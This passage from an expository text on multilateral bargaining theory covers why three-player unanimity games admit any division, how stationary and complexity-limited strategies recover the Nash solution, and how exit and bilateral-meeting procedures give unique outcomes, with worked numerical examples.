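| B answers A's offer of 0.4 | 0.9 by rejecting | 0.4 by accepting |
| A or C answers B's demand for the whole unit in the next round | 0 by accepting | 0 by rejecting |

In the last row, A and C gain nothing by rejecting B's demand, because the next proposer would again propose the whole unit for B.

Sometimes a proposer has to give everything to another player. Suppose A proposes to keep 0.2 and give B 0.7 and C 0.1. C rejects, B proposes next, and the players expect B to give C the whole unit. If B asks for a share instead, at least one of A and C is offered less than half, and that player rejects the offer and gets everything a round later. B gets nothing either way, so giving C the whole unit is as good for B as any other proposal, which is all that subgame perfection requires.

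### Why A can't pay off both responders

To make sure that neither B nor C rejects, A would have to offer each of them at least 0.9, because either could be the one who gets the whole unit next. That would take 1.8 units. A would have to offer this much even though B and C can't both receive the whole unit, because a single rejection defeats the proposal.

With two players, A would need only one responder to accept. She could offer him slightly more than 0.9 and keep almost 0.1, whatever he expected to get by refusing. Shaked and Sutton's uniqueness proof uses this to show that m ≥ 1 − δM, where m and M are the least and the most a proposer can get. The proposer therefore gets a positive share even if M is 1.

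With three players, A can secure only 1 − 2δM. If M is 1 and δ is at least 1/2, this is zero or less, so nothing prevents m from being 0. If some players can end up with nothing, another can end up with everything, so M can be 1.

The third player also changes who loses when an offer is rejected. With two players, a responder who holds out can gain only from the proposer's share, and delay reduces what there is to gain. When B rejects A's offer in the example, B's share rises from the original 0.2 to the whole unit. Only 0.1 of the extra 0.8 comes from A's original share, and the other 0.7 comes from C, who did nothing wrong.

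In a group of n players, if the proposer keeps anything, at least one of the n − 1 responders gets less than 1/(n − 1). *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives this fraction as the threshold for δ. The threshold is 1/3 for four players and 1/10 for eleven, so larger groups can sustain arbitrary divisions with less patience. For two players it would be 1, but δ is always below 1.

The threshold also depends on the players' utilities. If C has utility √x for a share of x, as in the earlier example, C values 0.81 of the unit now as much as the whole unit a round later. In general, A would have to offer B a share of δ and C a share of δ². This leaves nothing for A if δ + δ² is at least 1, which happens when δ is about 0.62 or more. Every division is then an equilibrium outcome, including the Nash solution of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a division of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

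Moving δ closer to 1, which leads two players to the Nash solution, here only makes the reward for rejecting an offer more valuable.

### The order and form of the answers

Who proposes after a rejection matters little. In the version that Ray presents, the first player to reject makes the next proposal, so a player who rejects A's offer can demand the whole unit. The others accept because the demand follows a justified rejection. If A had made the same demand without that justification, someone would have rejected it. A responder who refuses a justified demand becomes the next proposer but gets nothing, because someone will reject any proposal that gives that responder a share.

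It matters more whether the responders answer one at a time or vote simultaneously. Suppose they answer one at a time and A offers each of them slightly more than δ. If B has accepted, C accepts too, because even getting the whole unit a round later would be worth only δ. B knows this and accepts for the same reason. A can therefore secure almost 1 − 2δ. If δ is 0.4, she can't end up with less than 0.2, so the result requires δ to be at least 1/2.

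Haller (1986), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining of N ≥ 3 Players*, showed that with simultaneous votes the result holds for every δ. Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, explains how. The responders accept only the exact proposal they expect. After any other proposal, the players expect the next proposer to get the whole unit.

Suppose δ is only 0.1 and A surprises the others by offering them 0.4 each. If they reject, B gets the whole unit a round later, which is worth 0.1 now, and C gets nothing. Both would do better if the offer passed. But each expects the other to reject it, so neither thinks their own vote matters. If C answered after B, this equilibrium would fail, because C would accept once B had accepted.

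A responder in this position loses nothing by voting yes, and would gain if the other voted yes by mistake. Carvalho therefore asks which divisions remain possible if players occasionally make voting mistakes. Haller's strategies no longer work, because it's now worth voting for a good offer in case the other responder votes for it too. Herrero's strategies also fail, because players who expect to get nothing would rather keep rejecting and hope that someone else makes a mistake. But Carvalho finds more complex strategies, which reward players for following the rules and still make every division an equilibrium outcome.

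### Agreements that come late or never

With three players, the same rewards that sustain an unequal division can also sustain a pointless delay.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the players expect to agree on an equal split in the third round. In the first two rounds, the proposer asks for the whole unit and the others reject. At the start, the eventual agreement is worth 0.81/3 = 0.27 to each player. A could propose the equal split immediately, which would give everyone a third. But B would reject it, because the players would then give B the whole unit in the next round. A would get nothing, so she does better to demand the whole unit, even though she knows the others will reject it.

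Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, and others mention that agreement can be delayed. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, found no published proof of this and gave one for the case where players vote simultaneously. The proof shows that the players can agree on any division in any round.

Carvalho also describes an equilibrium in which the players never agree. Every proposer asks for the whole unit, and each responder votes only for proposals that give that responder the whole unit. No proposal can satisfy both responders, so no player can bring about an agreement alone. The players lose the entire gain even though they know each other's preferences and nobody makes a mistake.

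### What remains of Nash's prediction

The Nash solution, here the equal split, is still an equilibrium outcome, and the players can reach it immediately. They also come close to it if their strategies ignore the history of the talks and δ is near 1. But the assumption that each player is rational, and knows the others are, no longer rules out other outcomes.

This doesn't mean that very unequal agreements or long delays are likely. Shaked's equilibrium requires the players to share precise expectations about what follows every possible offer. Suppose again that A keeps 0.2 and offers the others 0.4 each. If B expected C to get the whole unit after a rejection, and C expected B to get it, both would accept and A would double her share. The equilibrium doesn't explain how the players would come to share the right expectations.

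The strategies are simple. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, points out that they need only n + 1 states for n players, so limiting the number of states is not enough to exclude them. The difficulty is choosing among the equilibria rather than showing that they exist. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2021), in *Multi-lateral strategic bargaining without stationarity*, prove that subgame-perfect equilibria exist in a very broad class of bargaining games.

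Economists have tried to restore a unique equilibrium in two ways. One is to restrict the players' strategies, for example by requiring them to ignore history. Okbay lets players remember only the previous round, while Chatterjee and Sabourian assume that players prefer simpler strategies. The other is to change the bargaining procedure. Chae and Kim (2019) describe games with a unique equilibrium in which a proposer makes an offer to one other player at a time.

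*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) changes the game so that a rejection penalizes only the proposer, who drops out with probability 1 − δ. Its example is Belgium after the 2019 election, where the largest party had the first chance to form a government but ended up outside the coalition. Shaked's equilibrium fails in this game because players will no longer accept a share of zero. Suppose δ is 0.9 and B proposes to give A the whole unit. If C rejects, there is a 10% chance that B drops out and C bargains with A alone. C would then expect about 0.47, so rejecting is worth about 0.047 to C. There are still many equilibria, some with delay, but each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them and approaches an equal share as δ approaches 1.

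## When do history-independent strategies lead to the Nash solution?

Shaked's equilibrium depends on players remembering earlier offers and rewarding whoever refuses an excessive demand. In a stationary equilibrium, each player makes the same offer whenever they propose, and a responder considers only the current offer and who will propose next. A stationary equilibrium is still subgame perfect, so no player can gain by switching to another strategy, even one that depends on history.

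Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) prove in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* that stationary play leads any number of players to the Nash solution as δ approaches 1, provided that the Pareto frontier has no kinks.

### Three offers in rotation

Kultti and Vartiainen use the same rotation of proposers as in Shaked's example, but they allow n players and problems other than dividing a single good.

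In a stationary equilibrium, the players accept the first offer. If they were going to reject it and reach some agreement z later, the proposer could offer z at once. Everyone would accept, because refusing would only delay it.

Take again A, B and C, who divide one unit in that order of turns, with utilities x, x and √x for a share of x. Let a, b and c be the utilities that A, B and C get from their own offers. When A proposes, B's turn is one round away and C's is two rounds away, so A has to give B a utility of δb and C a utility of δ²c. The three offers therefore give the players these utilities:

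- A's offer: a, δb, δ²c
- B's offer: δ²a, b, δc
- C's offer: δa, δ²b, c

No proposer wastes any of the good, so the shares in each offer add up to 1. This gives three equations for the three unknowns. The table shows the solution.

| Proposer | Shares of A, B and C at δ = 0.9 | Shares of A, B and C at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.435, 0.405, 0.160 | 0.403, 0.401, 0.196 |
| B | 0.352, 0.450, 0.198 | 0.395, 0.405, 0.200 |
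| C | 0.391, 0.365, 0.244 | 0.399, 0.397, 0.204 |

At δ = 0.9, C accepts 0.160 from A, which is worth √0.160 = 0.40 to her. Waiting two rounds to make her own offer would be worth the same, 0.81 × √0.244 = 0.40. At δ = 0.99, all three offers are close to the Nash shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Herrero's thesis showed that the stationary equilibrium is unique when players divide a single good. Kultti and Vartiainen proved that at least one exists in more general problems. There may be several for a given δ, but they all have the same limit if the frontier is smooth.

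### Why equal products are not enough

The three offers have the same Nash product, δ³abc, because in each offer one player's utility is undiscounted, another's is multiplied by δ and the third's by δ². This product is 0.0705 at δ = 0.9 and 0.07154 at δ = 0.99, while the maximum is 0.07155. With n players, the factor δ³ becomes δ raised to the power n(n − 1)/2.

For two players, equal products were enough to lead to the Nash solution, because the offers lay on opposite sides of it along a curve. With three players, the frontier is a surface, and the agreements with a given product form a loop around the Nash solution, like a contour line around a hilltop. Three offers could converge to a point on such a loop, far from the Nash solution, and their products would still be equal.

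The timing of the turns prevents this. When the turn passes from A to B, A goes from proposing immediately to waiting two rounds, while B and C each wait one round less. At δ = 0.99, moving from A's offer to B's therefore lowers A's utility by about 2% and raises B's and C's by about 1% each. Moving from B's offer to C's instead lowers B's utility by about 2% and raises A's and C's by about 1% each. These moves go in different directions along the surface, so the three offers form a triangle, which keeps its proportions as it shrinks.

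A short stretch of a smooth contour line is almost straight, and the corners of a triangle can't all lie on a straight line. The offers can therefore share a contour line only if it curves tightly around them, which happens only at the top. Kultti and Vartiainen's proof makes this argument precise for n players.

A short calculation leads to the same conclusion. On a smooth frontier, offers that are very close together lie on an almost flat piece of the surface, so moving between them leaves some weighted sum of utilities nearly unchanged. Let m_A, m_B and m_C be the players' weighted utilities at the limit. Moving from A's offer to B's takes away 2% of m_A and adds 1% of m_B and 1% of m_C. For the total to stay the same,

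2m_A = m_B + m_C,

so m_A is the average of the other two. The other moves show that m_B and m_C are also averages of the other two, and this is possible only if all three are equal. The limit therefore makes the weighted gains equal, with weights that match the frontier's slope. As we saw earlier, only the Nash solution does this. With n players, whoever has just proposed loses n − 1 times as much in percentage terms as each of the others gains, and the argument is otherwise the same.

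### A player with nothing to bargain over

The calculation requires the frontier to have a single slope at the limit. Kultti and Vartiainen give an example where it doesn't. Players 1 and 2 can divide one unit of utility between them, and player 3 can get up to 1 regardless of how they divide it. By symmetry, the Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1).

The players again propose in the order 1, 2, 3. At δ = 0.9, there is a stationary equilibrium in which player 1 offers (0.369, 0.631, 0.81). As δ approaches 1, all three players' offers converge to (1/3, 2/3, 1).

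Player 2 does better than player 1 because he has a shorter wait to make a counteroffer. He can propose in the round after he rejects player 1's offer, but player 1 has to wait two rounds after rejecting his, because player 3 proposes in between. Player 1 is therefore like a player in a two-player game who is twice as impatient as her opponent, and Rubinstein's formula for unequal patience gives such a player a third. If players 2 and 3 swapped places in the order, player 1 would get two thirds instead.

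On a smooth frontier, the order of turns also gives each player a similar advantage over the player who moves just before. B waits less for a turn after A's offer than A does after B's, so B has an advantage over A. C has the same advantage over B, and A over C. These three advantages cancel out when any player's utility can be traded against any other's. In the kinked problem, player 3's utility doesn't trade off against anyone's, so only player 2's advantage over player 1 matters.

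At δ = 0.9, player 1 offers player 3 only 0.81, although player 3 could get 1 without lowering anyone else's utility. Player 1 would neither gain nor lose by offering more, so the problem has other stationary equilibria. Kultti and Vartiainen therefore tilt the frontier slightly, so that raising player 3's utility always lowers the others' utility a little. The equilibrium is then unique, and its limit is still close to (1/3, 2/3, 1).

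Rounding the kink slightly would make the frontier smooth, but a smooth frontier that bends sharply causes similar trouble unless δ is extremely close to 1. Suppose C's utility from a share of x is x raised to the power 0.01. One hundredth of the good then gives her a utility of 0.955, so she is almost as easy to satisfy as player 3. The frontier is smooth, and the Nash shares are 0.4975, 0.4975 and 0.005. The table shows what A offers when she proposes first.

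| δ | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.425 | 0.573 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.004 |
| limit | 0.4975 | 0.4975 | 0.005 |

At δ = 0.9, the offer is almost the same as in the kinked problem. Even when a round of delay reduces payoffs by only 1%, B gets about a third more than A. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the product rule is a good approximation whenever offers follow each other quickly. How quickly they must follow depends on how sharply the frontier bends.

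Kultti and Vartiainen suggest two ways to interpret the example. Rounding off a kink hardly changes the Nash solution but can greatly change the limit of the bargaining game, so one could conclude that the game is too sensitive to details of the physical situation. Or one could criticize Nash's independence axiom because it doesn't distinguish a player whose payoff depends on the others' from one whose payoff doesn't.

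### When the next proposer is random

Real negotiations rarely follow a strict rotation. A chairperson may propose more often, or whoever has just proposed may propose again. Britz and colleagues allow for this by choosing the proposer with a Markov chain, so each player's probability of proposing next depends only on who proposed last. After each rejection, the talks also break down with a small probability, and δ is now the probability that they continue.

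As δ approaches 1, the offers in every stationary equilibrium converge to a weighted Nash solution. A player's weight is the fraction of all proposals that the player would make in the long run if the talks never ended. The result relies on these assumptions:

- The feasible set is closed and convex, it includes agreements that benefit everyone, and players can discard utility. Gains are bounded.
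- If one player can gain at nobody's expense, some other agreement is better for everybody. This excludes problems like the one with player 3.
- The frontier has no kinks.
- The turn to propose can eventually pass from any player to any other.
- The probability of breakdown is the same after every rejection, and everyone then gets the disagreement utility.

Suppose that after A's offer fails, A proposes again with probability 1/2 and B proposes otherwise. After B's offer C always proposes, and after C's offer A does. If μ_A, μ_B and μ_C are the long-run fractions, then

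μ_A = ½μ_A + μ_C, μ_B = ½μ_A, μ_C = μ_B.

The fractions must add up to 1, so they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If all three players had utilities equal to their shares, these fractions would also be their limiting shares. With C's utility equal to √x, the shares approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The weights would be the same if A chaired the talks and made every second proposal, with B and C equally likely to make each of the others. In the limit, the weights depend only on the long-run fraction of proposals that each player makes.

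We can see why by looking at what a proposer gains from the turn. Suppose the players divide one unit and have utilities equal to their shares. A responder gets exactly what refusing would be worth. A refusal would lose a fraction 1 − δ of the unit on average, and the proposer keeps this amount. A player's share is therefore the sum of what she would collect on all her future turns:

(1 − δ) × (p₀ + δp₁ + δ²p₂ + …),

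where p_t is the probability that she proposes in round t. When δ is close to 1, this is close to the long-run fraction of rounds in which she proposes. If A chairs the talks and proposes first, the formula gives her 1/(1 + δ), the same as in Rubinstein's two-player game. On a curved but smooth frontier, the same reasoning applies to weighted utilities, because the offers draw together on an almost flat piece of it.

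The arrangement of the turns matters when δ is below 1. Suppose each of three players keeps the turn with probability 0.9 after proposing and otherwise passes it to one of the other two at random. All three have equal weights, but the first proposer gets 0.617 at δ = 0.9 and 0.375 at δ = 0.99, compared with a third in the limit as δ approaches 1.

Britz and colleagues' theorem covers several earlier results. With a fixed rotation, every player makes 1/n of the proposals, so the limit is the ordinary Nash solution, as Kultti and Vartiainen found. If a fixed lottery chooses the proposer in every round, each player's weight is their probability of being chosen. Miyakawa showed this in 2006, as did Laruelle and Valenciano in 2008, in a study relating bargaining power in committees to the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power. The lottery result also follows from an earlier model by Hart and Mas-Colell.

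These weights reflect a source of bargaining power other than patience and the number of people on a side. All the players here have a veto and face the same risk of breakdown, but some would get to propose more often if bargaining continued. That prospect gives them more power, even though everyone accepts the first offer.

### Choosing a point on a line

The theorem requires that players can trade utility in every direction. They can't do this when the group chooses a single number, such as a tax rate or the location of a school along a road, because any change affects everyone at once. Britz and colleagues contrast their result with a model by Herings and Predtetchinski, who kept the Markov chain but placed the alternatives on a line and let each player's utility fall in proportion to the distance from her favourite point. In that model, the limit is still unique, but it has no general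 relationship to the weighted Nash solution or to the median player's favourite.

For example, suppose three people choose a number between 0 and 1. Their favourites are 0, 0.2 and 1, and each person's utility is 1 minus the distance between the chosen number and her favourite. Each gets zero utility if they disagree, and all three are equally likely to propose in any round.

When δ is close to 1, only a narrow range of numbers is acceptable to all three people. The first and second people both want a number below that range, so they propose its lower end. The third person proposes its upper end. As δ approaches 1, the range shrinks to 1/3, the same limit as if two people had a favourite of 0 and one had a favourite of 1. The Nash solution is higher, about 0.362, because raising the number reduces the second person's utility by a smaller fraction than the first person's. The median favourite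 is 0.2, so all three predictions differ.

### When the rejecter proposes next

In the models so far, rejecting an offer doesn't affect who proposes next. In many negotiations, though, whoever rejects an offer is expected to make a counter-offer. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski analysed such procedures in *On the convergence to the Nash bargaining solution for action-dependent bargaining protocols* (2014). Stationary offers again converge to a weighted Nash solution, but a player's weight depends on her chance of proposing after she rejects an offer. Her chance of proposing after someone else's rejection doesn't affect the equilibrium offers.

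This makes sense because a responder deciding whether to refuse considers only what would follow her own refusal. Suppose A always proposes next if she rejects an offer, while B and C each have a 50% chance of proposing next if they reject one. The weights of A, B and C are then in the ratio 2:1:1. If each player's utility equals her share, A gets half of the good in the limit. If the rejecter always proposes next, all players have the same weight, and the limit is the ordinary Nash solution.

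If nobody can propose after rejecting an offer, each proposer can take the most that any agreement could give him. A responder who refuses has to respond to someone else's offer in the next round, and that proposer will offer no more than this one. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2013) noted in an earlier version of their paper that expected payoffs are then usually inefficient. If A, B and C are equally likely to propose first and the proposer takes the whole unit, each has an expected utility of 1/3. All of them would prefer the Nash shares, which give them utilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.447.

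The result doesn't extend to every rule of this kind. If the next proposer depends on both the previous proposer and the rejecter, there may be no stationary equilibrium without randomised strategies, and when one exists, it can involve delay.

Kultti and Vartiainen had already studied the case in which the rejecter always proposes next, with players who may differ in patience. In *Von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets, discounting, and Nash bargaining* (2007), they found that on a smooth frontier the limit is a weighted Nash solution in which player i's weight is −1/log δᵢ, or one divided by the player's discount rate, as in the two-player game.

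The same paper derives this limit without assuming any order of moves. Say that a player objects to an agreement x with another agreement y if she would rather have y a round later than x now. A set of agreements is stable if no player objects to any agreement in the set with another one in it, and for every agreement outside the set, some player objects with one inside. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the stable set contains every division that gives A and B at least 0.387 each and C at least 0.183. The most A can get in the set is 0.430, and she would rather wait a round for that than accept less than 0.387 now, because 0.9 × 0.430 = 0.387.

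If A proposes first and the rejecter always proposes next, A's stationary offer is this best division for her (0.430, 0.387, 0.183). As δ approaches 1, the stable set shrinks to the Nash solution. So we can also understand the game's stationary outcome as a standard for which demands are worth waiting for, even though the game has a specific order of moves.

A very large group also makes the first proposer's advantage negligible, but the resulting division can differ from the Nash solution. In *Bargaining with many players*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2008) replicate the whole group k times, with each copy bringing its own unit of the good, and keep δ fixed. With δ = 0.9, the share of each copy of A and B approaches about 0.404 as k grows, and the share of each copy of C approaches 0.191. These limits are close to the Nash shares of 0.4 and 0.2, but not equal to them, because a round of delay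 still noticeably reduces the players' payoffs.

### Is it reasonable to ignore the past?

The case for the product rule in these games depends on why players would ignore what happened earlier.

One argument for history-independent strategies is that the past doesn't affect what the players can still achieve. In the rotation game, if every player has made an offer and none was accepted, the players face the same game as at the start. Harsanyi and Selten proposed as a general principle that a player should act the same way at any two points where the rest of the game is the same. Britz and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which lets a player's reply depend on who made the offer even when that doesn't affect the rest of the game.

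But people react to the past. Someone who has just received an insulting offer may become less willing to compromise, and others may support her for standing up to it. Stationarity excludes this by assumption. Game theorists usually consider the ability to reward and punish past behaviour important in explaining other repeated interactions, so it would be odd to dismiss it in bargaining merely because it makes prediction harder.

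Chatterjee and Sabourian try to derive stationary behaviour instead of assuming it. Their players care first about their payoffs, but between two strategies with the same payoff they prefer the simpler one. Okbay quotes their definition, under which one strategy is more complex than another if the two are identical except that the first sometimes uses information from earlier stages where the second uses only information from the current stage.

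This preference works against strategies like Shaked's. In his equilibrium, the players agree in the first round, so they never use the instructions for rewarding a rejection. A player who drops these instructions gets the same payoff from a simpler strategy. Chatterjee and Sabourian prove that, in equilibrium, the players' behaviour is stationary and any agreement comes within the first n rounds. The limit on delay fits with stationarity, because players who reject every offer in a full rotation of n rounds and never change their behaviour will reject the same offers in the next rotation.

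Simplicity alone doesn't select the Nash solution. Chatterjee and Sabourian's result concerns Nash equilibria, which may rest on empty threats, and every division is still possible. For example, all three players could always propose 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C, and reject everything else. These strategies need no memory, and no one can gain by deviating alone. But B's threat to reject other offers is empty, because if A offered B more than 0.2 and C had already accepted, B would do better to accept.

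Chatterjee and Sabourian therefore add noise to the players' behaviour, so that unexpected offers sometimes occur and a foolish refusal leaves a player worse off. When players also prefer simpler strategies, only the division from the stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium remains. *N-Person Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, an earlier version of their paper, obtains the same results for strategies that a simple machine could carry out.

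This argument does support stationarity, but it depends on measuring complexity by how much players remember. If we counted the states in a strategy instead, Shaked's would also be simple. The preference for simplicity must also be strong enough to eliminate even a little memory, because a little is enough to bring back the other equilibria. Okbay had concluded that the equilibrium would be unique if players could remember only the previous round. But Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, proved that in a general class of games, sufficiently patient players who remember one round can sustain any agreement, or never agree at all. This holds even if their discount factors differ and they have no random signals to coordinate their strategies. Stationarity therefore can't be justified merely as an approximation for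 people with short memories.

A deadline gives another reason to focus on history-independent strategies. Suppose three players have utilities equal to their shares, take turns making offers and know which round will be the last. As with two players, we can work backwards from the last round to find a single division for each earlier one. The players cannot reward anyone for rejecting an offer, because the outcome of the later rounds is already determined. With sixty rounds and δ = 0.9, the first offer gives each player within 0.002 of what they would get in the stationary equilibrium of the game without a deadline.

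Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining*, reach a related conclusion for games with a deadline in which players get to make offers at random times. In continuous time, such a game can have subgame-perfect equilibria that depend on history. But equilibria of similar games with separate rounds can approximate only those in which players ignore the past except where it affects the rest of the game. Each player's expected payoff is the same in all of these equilibria.

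The deadline can be very distant, but everyone must know when it is and believe that the talks can't continue past it. A budget committee whose mandate expires on a fixed date might meet this condition. Countries negotiating a treaty are less likely to, because they can always schedule another meeting.

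## Which procedures give the Nash solution without restricting strategies?

In the unanimity game, a player can turn down a generous offer in the hope of getting shares that others were ready to take. Several economists changed the procedure to prevent this. In their games, a player who accepts a share can leave with it whatever the others do, so it can no longer be used to reward anyone else. The outcome is unique even if players remember the whole history of the talks.

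In Shaked's equilibrium with δ = 0.9, B refuses A's offer of 0.4 because he expects to get the whole unit a round later. If C can accept the same offer and leave, only 0.6 remains for A and B to share. As the next proposer in Rubinstein's two-player game, B would get 0.6/1.9, or 0.316, which is worth 0.284 now, so he does better to take the 0.4. C has no reason to stay either, since she would get nothing if B received the whole unit.

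### Three players and an exit

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, built the best-known game of this kind. With three players, it goes as follows:

- A proposes a share for everyone.
- B and C each accept or refuse.
- Anyone who accepts leaves with the share offered.
- Anyone who refuses continues to bargain with A over what is left. The next round begins with a proposal from a player who refused.

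A still proposes a division of the whole unit, but each responder accepts or rejects only their own share. Serrano describes an acceptance as a side deal, after which the responder leaves and the proposer acts as their legal representative.

Suppose all three players have utilities equal to their shares. If C leaves with c and B refuses, A and B play Rubinstein's game over the remaining 1 − c, and B proposes first. He would get (1 − c)/(1 + δ) a round later, so A has to offer him the present value of that amount. The same reasoning applies to C, which gives

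b = δ(1 − c)/(1 + δ) and c = δ(1 − b)/(1 + δ).

The solution is b = c = δ/(1 + 2δ), and A keeps 1/(1 + 2δ). When δ is 0.9, A gets 0.357 and the other two get 0.321 each. With n players, the proposer gets 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ) and everyone else gets δ times as much, so all the shares approach 1/n as δ approaches 1.

We still have to rule out other equilibria. Suppose A offers B and C slightly more than 0.321 each. If C accepts, B loses by refusing, because the two-player game that follows has only one equilibrium, which gives him nothing better. The offer can fail only if both refuse, each relying on the other to do the same. Since they would have to wait a round, each must then expect more than 0.321/0.9 = 0.357.

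B and C can't both get more than 0.357 from the next agreement. Suppose B proposes and C leaves with more than 0.357. Less than 0.643 remains for A and B, and A can secure 0.9/1.9 of it by refusing, so B gets less than 0.339. Krishna and Serrano's proof also covers the case where someone refuses the next offer, with the same result. Serrano explains the uniqueness by noting that nobody can punish a player for accepting.

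### From two players to any number

The game's connection with the consistency axiom is clearest when the players have different utility functions. Let xᵢ be the share that player i receives when somebody else proposes, and let α be the extra amount that goes to the proposer. Vartiainen (2011), in *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program*, shows that one set of shares satisfies

uᵢ(xᵢ) = δ × uᵢ(xᵢ + α) for every player, and x₁ + … + xₙ + α = 1.

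Each player is indifferent between taking xᵢ now and becoming the proposer a round later. In the running example, where C has utility √x for a share of x, α is 0.043 at δ = 0.9, and A gets 0.430, B gets 0.387 and C gets 0.183. These are also the stationary shares in the unanimity game where whoever rejects an offer proposes next, but the right to exit removes the need to assume that players ignore the past.

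Suppose B leaves with his 0.387 while C refuses. A and C have 0.613 left, and C proposes next. The equations for A and C are the same as before, with the same α, so C offers A 0.387 and keeps 0.226, which is worth as much to C as 0.183 a round earlier. B's departure changes nothing for the other two, as consistency requires. The proof can therefore start with two players and add one at a time. The unique outcome for two players determines the value of a single refusal among three, the unique outcome for three does the same among four, and so on. Serrano says that Lensberg's use of the axiom inspired the procedure.

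As δ approaches 1, α shrinks to zero. Becoming the proposer adds α to any player's share and multiplies her utility by 1/δ. So when α is tiny, the same small increase in share would raise everyone's utility by the same percentage, which is the condition for the Nash solution when people divide a good. At δ = 0.99 the shares are 0.403, 0.399 and 0.198, already close to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

### Meetings between two players at a time

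Players can also reach partial agreements in a series of two-person meetings. In *An N-person pure bargaining game* (1994), Chae and Yang study a variant of a game that Jun analysed in 1987. The proposer meets the responders one at a time instead of announcing a division to all of them, and the equilibrium is again unique.

It is less clear what an acceptance guarantees in this version. According to Kaptein's *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol*, the exits are temporary, so an acceptor waits away from the table until all the other meetings succeed, and a single refusal brings everyone back. That would protect an acceptor less than Krishna and Serrano's rule does. Serrano stresses that in both games, players can break a large negotiation into smaller pieces.

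*Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003) analyzes a game in which n players hold n − 1 two-player meetings, each with Rubinstein's rules. When two players agree, one leaves with a fixed share and the other goes on to the next meeting. Suh and Wen's two procedures differ in who leaves and who stays. Each has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the Nash solution as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

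With three players whose utilities equal their shares, we can find the limit without solving the whole game. A and B meet first. If one leaves with s, the other takes 1 − s to a meeting with C and gets about half of it. Either A or B can turn down an offer and propose the same arrangement with the roles exchanged. When the players lose almost nothing by waiting, leaving and staying must therefore be about equally good, so in the limit s = (1 − s)/2, which gives s = 1/3. C, who was not at the first meeting, also gets 1/3.

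Getting the Nash solution here depends on the players exchanging roles. If B must always be the one who leaves and A the one who stays, they bargain over payoffs of (1 − s)/2 for A and s for B, and the limit maximises the product of the two. B gets half of the unit, while A and C get a quarter each. Every agreement is still binding and the equilibrium is still unique, but the outcome is no longer the Nash solution of the three-person problem. A gets less than B because each unit B gives up is worth only half a unit to A, since C will get the other half.

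*Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol* (Suh and Wen, 2003) lets the players decide for themselves who leaves. Each player can either offer the other a share to leave with or demand a share and leave. If the players are patient enough, there are again many equilibria, including inefficient ones.

### Offers with and without conditions

Huang (2002), in *Multilateral bargaining*, distinguishes the unanimity game from the exit game by the kind of offer each allows. A conditional offer takes effect only if everyone else accepts theirs, while an unconditional offer takes effect as soon as its recipient accepts. The unanimity game allows only conditional offers, while the exit game lets each responder settle separately. In Huang's own game, the proposer makes offers to all the other players and can use both kinds. Huang proves that this game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium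 outcome for any number of players.

So the procedure doesn't have to force partial agreements on anyone. If a proposer worries that B and C will refuse a conditional offer because each expects the other to refuse, the proposer can make the same offer to C without the condition. C then has no reason to care what B does. But the proposer must have the power to carry out such a deal before the others have agreed, and this power is the part of the model that is hardest to find in practice.

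### When the gain comes last

In many pure bargaining problems, there is no gain to share until every player has signed. For example, a developer who needs three adjoining plots can't build on two. Krishna and Serrano thought their analysis covered both this case and the one where the gain already exists. Maurya (2015), in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, argues that their result doesn't cover this case, which includes land assembly and a firm's talks with several unions.

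In the three-player example, suppose δ is 0.9, each player's utility equals their share, C accepts 0.321 and B refuses. The consequences depend on when C receives her share and where it comes from.

| When C receives her 0.321 | What A and B still divide | Value to B of having refused | Value to C of having accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, out of a gain that already exists | 0.679 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
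| When B agrees too | 0.679 | 0.321 | 0.289 |
| At once, out of A's own money | 1 | 0.474 | 0.321 |

The first row is the exit game. In the second row C has a binding promise but no money, so B's refusal delays her payment, which is enough to create a second kind of equilibrium. Each proposer keeps 0.345, offers 0.345 to one of the others and offers 0.310 to the third. If A offers B and C only 0.33 each, both refuse, because each expects 0.345 in the next round. In the exit game C would take the 0.33, since 0.345 a round later is worth only 0.310 to her. Here she must wait for B anyway, so she is choosing between 0.33 and 0.345 at the same date, and she refuses. These divisions approach equal shares as δ approaches 1, so the example undermines the uniqueness result but is consistent with the prediction for very patient players.

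The third row is worse because the money A has paid to C is gone whatever happens next. A and B therefore bargain over the full unit, and B can expect nearly half of it. C could have expected the same by selling last. To persuade both to sell at once, A would have to pay them 0.474 each, which leaves her 0.053. With three owners she would have to pay 1.42 in total, more than the project is worth. This is the holdout problem familiar from land deals, in which each owner wants to be the last to sell.

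*Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete information* (2009) studies a game of this type, in which one player bargains with each of the others in turn and every deal is a binding cash contract. Under a weak form of stationarity, players who are patient enough can take a long time to agree. The possible delay grows quickly with the number of players, and when there are many, they may never agree. Partial agreements bind in this game too, so binding acceptances alone are not enough to give the Nash solution. The share that an acceptor takes must also reduce what the others have left to bargain over.

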